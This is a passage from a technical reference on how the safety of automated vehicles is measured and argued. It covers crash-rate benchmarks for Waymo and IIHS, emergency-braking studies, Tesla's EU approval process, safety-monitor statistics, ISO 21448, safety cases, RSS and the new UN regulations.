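Both crash counts have to use the same definition of a crash. In 2021, NHTSA began to require reports of crashes involving automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. At first, companies had to report any physical contact, and the agency raised the threshold only in June 2025. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes with an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share at around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a US research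 body funded by insurers.)

Different definitions of a crash can reverse the result of a comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. After they removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, 372 reports remained, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's cars seem to crash 83 percent more often. The researchers then judged from each incident's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for 64 of the 372, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent below the human rate.

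The counts being compared must also use the same unit. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. For the whole United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it has to compare its rate with the second figure. The human benchmark used earlier in this reference, 850,000 km between crashes, corresponds to the first figure. The second means that an average car is involved in a police-reported crash about every 490,000 km.

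The benchmark should also cover similar roads. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues excluded motorway crashes and mileage from the human data. In its own comparisons, Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where its cars drive most.

A confidence interval then shows how much of the difference could be chance. The human crash count is usually so large that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of crashes k in the fleet under study. A good approximation for the 95 percent limits is:

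rate ratio × e^(±1.96/√k)

With 64 crashes and a ratio of 0.32, this gives limits of 0.25 and 0.40, the same as Teoh and colleagues report. The interval does not reflect errors in the definition of a crash or the choice of benchmark.

### Emergency braking in customers' cars

IIHS president David Harkey told WTOP (2026) that AEB is one of the most effective safety features in new cars. IIHS and PARTS, a US research partnership that includes carmakers, often measure the effect of such a feature by pooling data on cars from several manufacturers. Waymo says AEB reduces crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front by about 50 percent. These make up about a quarter of all crashes, so AEB in every car would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Waymo cites the figure to argue that its own system does more, but halving a common type of crash is still a large benefit. However, a pooled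 average can hide a poor system. If two manufacturers sell the same number of cars and their systems prevent 70 and 30 percent of these crashes, the average is 50 percent.

Researchers often don't know how far each car has driven, so they can't calculate crashes per mile. One solution, called induced exposure, uses the number of crashes of a type that the feature shouldn't affect as a stand-in for distance. Suppose cars without automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit the car in front 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with AEB hit the car in front 500 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratio of the first type of crash to the second is 1 without AEB and 0.5 with it, so AEB seems to prevent half of the crashes in which a car hits the one in front.

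Unneeded braking can inflate this estimate. If it causes 100 additional crashes from behind, the cars with AEB are hit 1,100 times, the ratio falls to 0.45, and the estimated benefit rises from 50 to 55 percent. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a comparison crash that braking can't cause, such as being hit while parked. To find out whether AEB prevents more harm than it causes, they also have to count the crashes from behind as an outcome.

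Even a sound study of crash rates would probably not reveal a defect like the one in Hyundai's recall of 421,000 vehicles, described earlier. If each vehicle drove 15,000 km a year, the fleet covered about 9.5 billion km during the eighteen months in which Hyundai found 376 reports of sudden braking. At the average US rate, it would have been involved in about 19,000 police-reported crashes. The four reported crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a braking Hyundai would be too few to detect in that total.

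The reports revealed the defect but not how often it occurred. Drivers filed one report per 25 million km, far below the limit of one unneeded braking event per million km in the earlier example. But if drivers reported only one event in 25, the true rate was right at that limit. Engineers can use complaints after release to learn what to repair, but to measure a rate they need recordings of every activation from a known number of cars.

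### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo publishes both its driverless mileage and its crashes, so researchers can calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers, and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extends the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

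Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. There were about 183 injury crashes instead of an expected 1,024, and three serious ones instead of 58. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95 percent confidence intervals for these reductions are 79 to 85 percent and 85 to 99 percent. The second interval is wider because it is based on only three crashes.

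The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. The table shows the main types of injury crash in Waymo's data.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
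| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| After an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front to rear. In their smaller data set, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. The interval for being hit runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often, so chance could explain that reduction. Unneeded braking would mostly add to crashes in which the Waymo car is hit from behind, so these are the crashes to check for it. The 40 percent figure doesn't show that Waymo's cars brake unnecessarily, because a car can also be hit while it waits at a red light.

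### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues provide a check from outside Waymo, although they rely on the company's mileage figures and their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Their human benchmark comes from about 222 billion miles of driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For injury crashes, they find a rate ratio of 0.19, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32, based on 14 Waymo crashes.

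The researchers' judgement of which incidents people would report is subjective, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 203 police-reported crashes. Their count would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they considered too minor. The researchers also counted all the doubtful cases against Waymo. Without those cases, 25 crashes remain, 88 percent fewer than at the human rate.

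Waymo's overall crash rate was 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 76 percent lower in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that this gap may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The injury data support this explanation, since human drivers in the two cities had almost the same rate of police-reported injury crashes, but San Francisco had far fewer reported crashes without injuries. If its police record fewer minor crashes, the human benchmark there is too low. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in San Francisco and 81 percent lower in Phoenix, though these figures come from only about five and seven Waymo crashes, respectively. The Austin result, 3 percent above the human rate, is based on two crashes and means very little.

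Waymo finds a much larger reduction in San Francisco, 90 percent fewer injury crashes, mainly because its benchmark is much higher. The benchmark is higher partly because it corrects for the roughly 32 percent of human injury crashes that go unreported. The table compares Waymo's benchmarks with the human rates from the IIHS study, divided by 0.68 to make the same correction. All figures are injury crashes per million miles.

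| City | Human rate in the IIHS study | Same rate, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The correction accounts for almost the entire gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high. Location probably explains the remaining difference, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive. The periods also differ. Waymo's approach is better matched in principle, but its result depends heavily on the weighting. Against the corrected rate without the weighting, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64 percent instead of 90.

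### Other explanations for the difference

Of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could be injured. If we count crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes, 15 of the 33 occupied cars and 6 of the 31 empty ones were in an injury crash. If the empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, the total would have risen from 21 to roughly 29, which is still about 60 percent below the human rate. Waymo points out that its reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is about as large, and airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied.

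Speed is harder to rule out as an explanation. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo's cars mostly drive on slow roads, where severe crashes are less likely, or that they avoid crashes especially well on faster roads. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to distinguish these explanations.

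Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car and have modern safety equipment. To account for this, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and included a comparison with recent models that have assistance systems. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than the recent models. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Claims data also don't depend on crashes being reported to the police.

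The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is appropriate for estimating the effect of replacing average drivers with driverless cars, but a careful, sober driver would be much harder to beat. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't in itself make a driverless car safe. Crash rates also leave out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine.

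### What the federal records lack

Teoh and colleagues consider their method of reading every report unsustainable as fleets grow. They started with 1,692 federal records, which described 977 incidents because companies had filed updates as new records and two companies sometimes had to report the same crash. Some descriptions were redacted completely, and others used vague phrases such as "minor damage". The injury categories also differ from those in police data.

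The most serious gap is mileage, which companies don't have to report. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars operated by Cruise, which stopped driverless service in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, they couldn't tell whether that number was high or low. They want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, so that researchers can calculate crash rates directly.

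*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among crashes that have occurred, so it doesn't need mileage. This comparison can show that a system is relatively prone to one kind of crash, but not whether it crashes more or less often overall, because a system that halved every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

### Whether the record is long enough to judge deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and groups them with serious injuries. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. They had none, but a fleet with the human rate would have a 33 percent chance of the same result. The data are compatible with a fatal crash rate up to 2.7 times the human rate.

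Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would lead to about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no more than one, this would show at 95 percent confidence that their rate is lower. Two would narrowly fall short. Waymo counts three crashes with serious injury or death but does not separate the two, so this total is not enough to tell whether its fatal crash rate is lower. The choice of human benchmark also matters a great deal, because fatal crashes depend strongly on speed and the IIHS figure includes many fast roads.

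### How far the distances have caught up

For crashes and injuries, these distances are long enough that RAND's conclusion that driving alone can't demonstrate safety no longer holds. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet needs 161 million miles to show that its injury rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Waymo has driven more than that, and IIHS needed only 50 million miles because the difference was much larger than 20 percent.

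Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly equal the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required without a death. This comparison needs fewer miles than they required, because their benchmark is deaths per mile, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its vehicles. With the IIHS benchmark, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

Crash records cannot yet show a small reduction in deaths. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need 56 years to cover the 11.3 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to demonstrate a 20 percent reduction. The result would also be an average over many software versions, which Waymo combines because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group.

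Waymo also drove these miles after it had begun carrying passengers without a driver. It covered 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its service to the public there. Human drivers would average only 0.3 police-reported crashes over that distance. Waymo therefore had to rely on other evidence when it decided to start, and any new company would have to do the same. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo enters later.

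### Supervised driving and the Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Tesla's assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains legally responsible. A cabin camera checks whether the driver is paying attention. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system in April 2026 after 18 months of testing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. The RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) describes as an exemption for new technologies that don't comply with existing rules.

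In June, Dutch authorities said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents". This figure came after the approval, so it can't have been a reason for that decision, but it could support a wider approval. The strength of this evidence depends on which incidents count as relevant. At the average US rate, human drivers would be involved in about 49 police-reported crashes over that distance, so having none would be strong evidence that the driver and the system are safe together. If only deaths count, the expected number at the US rate is 0.16, and average drivers would have an 85 percent chance of having none. Dutch rates differ from US rates, but not by enough to close the gap between these two cases.

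The average car had driven only 600 km with the system. Most drivers were therefore still getting used to it and may not yet have become less attentive. Even a perfect record would show how the car and its driver performed together, not how the software would perform alone.

Drivers also choose when to switch an assistance system on, so simply comparing its crash rate with the average for human driving is misleading. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million km on motorways and four in towns, and drive equal distances on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million km. If 90 percent of the distance driven with the system is on motorways and the system has no effect on safety, its average is 1.3. A manufacturer could then advertise 48 percent fewer crashes, even though the system had not prevented any. A fair comparison needs mileage by type of road and must include crashes in which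 the driver took over just before the impact. To capture such crashes, the US reporting rules for driverless cars include any crash in which the automation was active within the previous 30 seconds.

In its public case for the system in Europe, Tesla has stressed how widely people use it. Tesla said on 1 September that more than 70,000 customers were using it, UNN reports. This number describes exposure and is not evidence of safety without the distances driven and a defined count of errors. Data from driving in the United States would not supply that evidence, because the European version is more cautious and monitors the driver more closely.

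The main objections are to what the system lets drivers do. Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed a feature that lets the driver set a speed above the limit. In April, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one national approval. In September, the council urged regulators to reject the system because of the speed feature, according to Bhattacharjee's *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech*.

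In response, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and, under a compromise with Germany, reduced how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 percent. A car has 125 percent more kinetic energy at 50 percent over the limit than at the limit, and 21 percent more at 10 percent over. The change therefore removes most of the additional danger but not all of it. Regulators can't judge from the 24 million km whether the rest is acceptable, since the effect of speed appears mainly in severe crashes, which are too rare to measure over that distance.

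By early December 2026, the EU had not decided whether to approve Tesla's driver-assistance system. Grassi reports in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* that the responsible committee had moved its meeting from 1 to 15 December, and that the agenda allows for a vote without guaranteeing one. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Twelve countries already permit the system, but the owners' magazine Tesla Mag calculates in *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) that they have only 28.6 percent of the population. Germany supports approval. TechCentral.ie reports that France will not authorise the system in its present form, while Tesla Mag writes that the French government has not stated a position. Even with Germany and France, supporters would miss both thresholds, with 14 states and 62.4 percent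 of the population. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and every national approval that relies on it would end too.

### When records don't say what went wrong

A phrase such as "relevant incidents" leaves out the kind of error as well as the number. Salako and Muhammad calculate how much leaving out the kind of error can matter. In their example, a safety monitor checks each manoeuvre the driving software plans, and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily, with probability P, or by missing a danger, with probability Q. An assessor wants to be confident that the total, P + Q, is low enough, and uses the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier.

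If the monitor never fails, a claim based on its record still holds when the record omits failure types. There are no failures to classify, so the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions with or without that detail.

In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence, while one who knows the type of failure, and applies the same caution to each type, would need about 10 trillion.

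Knowing how a monitor failed can be much stronger evidence than knowing only that it failed. For example, an assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor sometimes misses a danger but never intervenes unnecessarily. If the monitor then intervenes unnecessarily, the assessor has to consider that it may be a bad one, because a good one might never do this. A record that says only "one failure" is weaker evidence, since a good monitor could also have failed by missing a danger. In the most cautious version of the calculation, no number of later successes restores the assessor's confidence after an unnecessary intervention. Later successes can restore it if there is evidence that even good monitors sometimes fail in both ways.

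Assessors who have only coarse records can still make a conservative claim by calculating the confidence level for every possible combination of failures and using the lowest. Two unlabelled failures could be two unneeded interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. If the confidence levels for these combinations were 95, 60 and 85 percent, the assessor could claim only 60 percent. Salako and Muhammad prove that this method is conservative, because the confidence from a coarse record is always a weighted average of the levels for the possible combinations, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

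Totals from crash records can also hide differences between types of crash. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were in 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, about 65 percent fewer than expected at the human rate. Crashes in which the Waymo car hit the car in front were down 91 percent, but the result for being hit from behind was much weaker and less certain. The total would have hidden this difference if the records had not shown which car hit the other.

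Doubts about independence remain even with better labels. Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who suspects that successes come in runs, for instance because a car stays on easy roads for a long time. As failure-free decisions accumulate, this assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

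The labels can also be wrong, because engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened. Salako and Muhammad leave such errors out of their model.

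## Statistical evidence within a wider safety argument

An error count supports a safety claim only if engineers can also show that they recognised the errors, drove in the right places and kept the software unchanged. ISO 21448 sets out a process for gathering this evidence, and the field test comes late in that process.

### The ISO 21448 process

Engineers first describe the function and its operational design domain, and identify hazardous behaviour such as unneeded braking. They then look for functional insufficiencies that could cause this behaviour, and for the circumstances, called triggering conditions, in which they do. For example, if a radar can't measure height, an overhead sign is a triggering condition, because the software may mistake it for a stopped car. When the risk is too high, engineers improve the function or restrict its use, then repeat the analysis.

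The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the system copes, and engineers have checked | Area 2: engineers know the problem and have to reduce the risk |
| Unknown | Area 4: the system would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: a danger that nobody has found yet |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the residual risk is acceptable. Engineers can stage known scenarios on a track or in simulation, but they have to search for unknown ones, for instance with long drives in varied traffic. Discovering a dangerous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves it to area 1.

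Field-test statistics apply to area 3. Engineers use an error-free distance, calculated as in Annex C, to argue that the dangers they haven't found add little risk. The same drive is also supposed to find those dangers, but an error-free drive reveals no new hazardous scenarios. Driving through unusual conditions may reveal several, but may also produce errors that fail the zero-event test.

Poddey and colleagues consider insufficiencies more fundamental than the conditions that trigger them. If engineers program a car to ignore every overhead sign on its map, it may still brake for a low bridge or a steel plate. A radar that measures height could solve all three problems. A list of triggering conditions is therefore useful mainly for finding the underlying weakness.

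The 2018 draft of the standard applied only to level 2 systems and relied heavily on the statistical methods of driver assistance. One analysis found that the draft offered little help with unknown dangers in complex systems, and recommended that any extension to higher levels include continuous checking after release. The 2022 edition covers emergency interventions and automation levels 1 to 5, and has a clause on monitoring and responding to problems during operation. This closes part of the gap, but manufacturers still have to work out how to show that a test is representative, and the worked distance calculation is still for AEB, where a human is driving.

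### What each kind of evidence can find

Poddey and colleagues propose combining system analysis, simulation, real-world observation and monitoring after release. They argue that each is incomplete, and that heavy investment in one can't make up for neglecting the others.

A driverless car, for example, has to detect stopped vehicles on a motorway in the rain. Engineers can use the physics of its sensors to calculate how much rain shortens their range, but they may not think of the dense spray behind lorries. They can vary range and speed across thousands of simulations to find out when the car stops too late, but the simulations include only the kinds of spray that someone has modelled. Test drives expose the sensors to real spray, although a test fleet may encounter only a few heavy storms. Customers' cars will drive through many more, so monitoring them can reveal rarer problems, but by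 then people are already at risk. Engineers then use what they learn to correct the analysis and the simulation.

Engineers need different methods to find a problem depending on whether the car behaves as they expect. The table summarises the main cases that Poddey and colleagues distinguish.

| Behaves as expected | Safe | Monitored | How engineers can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Tests based on their own model of the system |
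| No | Yes or no | Yes | A monitor reports the deviation, ideally before anyone is hurt |
| No | No | No | Serious harm that their models can't explain |
| No | Yes, by chance | No | Only by observing real traffic, since their own tests seem to confirm the false belief |

Monitoring is meant to move as many cases as possible from the last two rows into the second. Poddey and colleagues therefore want engineers to write down a design's assumptions and, where they can, build a monitor that detects when one fails.

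### An assumption monitor from failure to repair

The motorway car drives at 100 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², it needs 78 metres to stop. Its engineers assume that its sensors detect a stopped car from at least 120 metres away in all permitted weather.

*The signal.* The car has a map with the exact positions of signposts and records the distance at which its sensors first detect each one. If three posts in a row are detected only within 120 metres, the monitor reports that the assumption has failed. Checking the sensors against the map matters because they can't report an object they have missed. Poddey and colleagues likewise want monitors that don't share the limitations of the model they check.

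As a fallback, the car first tries to recover normal operation by cleaning the sensor covers. If it still detects the posts only at 60 metres, it slows to at most 86 km/h, the speed from which it can stop within 60 metres. In worse conditions it leaves the motorway or stops in a safe place. Poddey and colleagues use the term "degradation" for such a reduction in function.

The car sends its records to the manufacturer, whose engineers discover that the cause is spray behind lorries. They can move a sensor or exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, but they also have to correct the written assumption and check every test result that relied on it. If the written requirements mention rain but not spray, improving the rain filter won't be enough. Poddey and colleagues point out that engineers can't recover something they left out at an early stage by refining later ones, so they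 have to return to the stage where they left it out.

The monitor has its own errors. If posts are 500 metres apart and the car detects one in 20 late by chance, three late detections in a row occur about once every 4,000 km, and the car slows down unnecessarily. Requiring more than three would reduce these false alarms but delay the response to real spray. Signposts are also metal and easy to detect, so the monitor might raise no alarm while the sensors fail to detect a dark tyre on the road.

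Poddey and colleagues add a second barrier for such cases. Alongside assumptions, engineers define constraints that the car must always satisfy, such as being able to stop within the distance it can see. If an assumption fails, an enforced constraint can still prevent harm. In this example, though, enforcing the constraint depends on correctly measuring how far the car can see, so the two barriers aren't fully independent.

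Poddey and colleagues give formal procedures for refining a design and its evidence together, but don't demonstrate them on a real vehicle. At each stage of these procedures, engineers must check that the evidence meets certain quality criteria. They say that deriving these criteria is complex, partly because the criteria depend on how much risk society accepts.

### A small safety case

Manufacturers bring such evidence together in a safety case. It starts with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. The University of York publishes a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex and changing environments.

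In this invented example, a company wants to start a driverless taxi service in one city. It treats one injury crash per 2 million km as tolerable and estimates that one in 20 dangerous errors would lead to an injury crash if nobody corrected it. The tolerable rate is therefore one dangerous error per 100,000 km. Reviewers count dangerous errors even when the safety driver corrects them, and they find none in 300,000 km of test driving. The statistical claim is that, at 95 percent confidence, the system makes fewer than one dangerous error per 100,000 km.

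The company can conclude that the service is safe enough only if it can also support these six claims.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise every dangerous error | A second team reviews a sample | If they miss half, the true error rate can be twice the stated limit |
| Test routes and conditions match the service | Comparison of roads, weather and times of day | The result applies to different driving |
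| The service uses the tested software | Version records | The result describes an older system |
| At most one dangerous error in 20 injures someone | Simulations of what would have happened | At one in 10, injuries can be twice as frequent as tolerated |
| No single event disables many cars at once | Calculations of remote-assistance capacity in a power cut | The count per kilometre misses a major risk |
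| One injury crash per 2 million km is tolerable | Human crash rates and public discussion | The company has tested against the wrong limit |

The statistical claim depends on the reviewers, the routes and the software version. The company needs the other three claims to get from an error rate to a conclusion about safety. If reviewers miss half the errors and one error in 10 injures someone, the service could have four times the tolerable rate of injury crashes, even though the calculation is correct.

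### Why the evidence doesn't add up to one number

Even if the company's experts are 95 percent sure of each of the six supporting claims, they can't tell from this alone how sure they should be that all six are true. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent. If the claims would all fail together, for instance because the same hurried team did all the work, it is 95 percent. If no two could fail together, it is 70 percent. Engineers rarely have data on which case is closest to the truth.

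The 95 percent figure is also hard to justify for a claim about reviewers' competence, because there is usually no large set of similar reviews from which to calculate a frequency.

Poddey and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no unified theory existed for integrating such different kinds of evidence. Researchers had already proposed methods, including the Bayesian network in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2011). A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain claims linked by probabilities. Experts state how confident they are in each piece of evidence and how strongly it supports the claims above it, and a computer calculates confidence in the overall conclusion. Engineers can see each judgement and change it to test how much the conclusion depends on it.

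Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed a range of such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They objected that proponents usually offer one example with a plausible result instead of testing whether the method leads to good decisions, and they showed that the methods can produce implausible results. Averaging can do this. If experts are 98 percent confident in five claims and 10 percent confident in the sixth, the average is 83 percent. But if the sixth claim is that reviewers recognise dangerous errors, the safety case has failed. Multiplying the values avoids this problem but assumes that the claims are independent. These calculations can help engineers find the weakest part of an argument, but a score above a threshold is little reason to let a car onto the road.

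### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually know what conclusion it is supposed to support. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that this invites confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

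A British military accident gives this objection some weight. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this made them less careful in looking for hazards that its operating record could not reveal.

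Defenders of safety cases reply that people are biased in any assessment, and that a written argument at least lets outsiders see which claims to challenge. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want engineers to search actively for "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be false) and record how they dealt with each one. In the taxi example, a defeater for the claim about reviewers might be that their search software recognises only people on foot.

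This answers the objection only if the people who look for defeaters are independent and can delay the release. A team that wants to finish may list only doubts that it can easily dismiss. Leveson's alternative is also compatible with a safety case, since engineers can use the results of a search for hazards as evidence in it. Poddey and colleagues take a similar approach that builds on her work. Before they choose a technical solution, they derive constraints from the losses that must not happen.

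### Responsibility-sensitive safety

A mathematical proof could replace some of this judgement. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a model called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which had a commercial interest in a standard of this kind.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that validation by mileage is infeasible. It puts the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving and assumes society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. It estimates that demonstrating this would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. The distance is so large mainly because of the thousandfold target, which the paper bases on airbags and aviation standards. But demonstrating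 that target with 95 percent confidence would take three times as many hours, or 90 billion miles.

They don't think simulation solves the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts the crash rate of one driving policy can be wrong about the next. For example, a new policy might very occasionally make a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers don't react to it as humans would, the simulator will miss the danger, however accurate it was for the old policy.

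RSS turns the legal duty of care into rules that engineers can check. The rule for following another car gives a minimum distance:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

The rear car drives at speed v₁ and the front car at v₂. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the distance calculated from these values is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Similar rules cover cars side by side, right of way and places where the view is blocked.

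With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking values of 6 and 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 39 metres. If every assumption holds, a car that keeps this distance can't hit the car in front, however many kilometres it drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to prove that a car following all the rules never causes an accident, and that there would be no accidents if every road user followed them. They accept that nobody can guarantee a car will never be in an accident, since other road users can always drive into it.

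If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required distance rises to 50 metres. A car following at 39 metres could then hit it at about 42 km/h, even though its software followed the rule. Engineers could assume harder braking, but larger gaps encourage other drivers to cut in and can slow traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the model to allow for reasonable mistakes by others without making the car overly defensive, and they leave the parameter values to be discussed with regulators.

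A proof about responsibility can also leave out harm that a car helps cause. Under the distance rule, a driver who follows too closely is responsible for hitting a car that brakes suddenly. If that car braked for an object that wasn't there, it still contributed to the crash.

The rules also depend on correct information about the surroundings. If the sensors miss a stopped lorry, the software applies the rules to an empty road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues validate sensing separately, with independent subsystems and about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. As with the redundant channels discussed earlier, a test this short is enough only if the subsystems fail independently. RSS therefore greatly reduces the statistical evidence needed for the planning software, but the evidence on sensing still depends on this independence, which engineers find very hard to demonstrate.

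### What regulators now require

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

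Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

Neither version sets a number of test kilometres or a maximum crash rate, judging by the drafts. Japan's representative explained to the forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley describes the January draft of the global regulation in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under that draft, manufacturers have to:

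- run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, with independent audits
- describe the operational design domain, including roads, weather, lighting and other traffic
- combine track tests, real-world tests and simulation, and show that the simulation is credible
- present a safety case that the system is free from unreasonable risk
- record safety-related data, investigate incidents and report them to the authorities.

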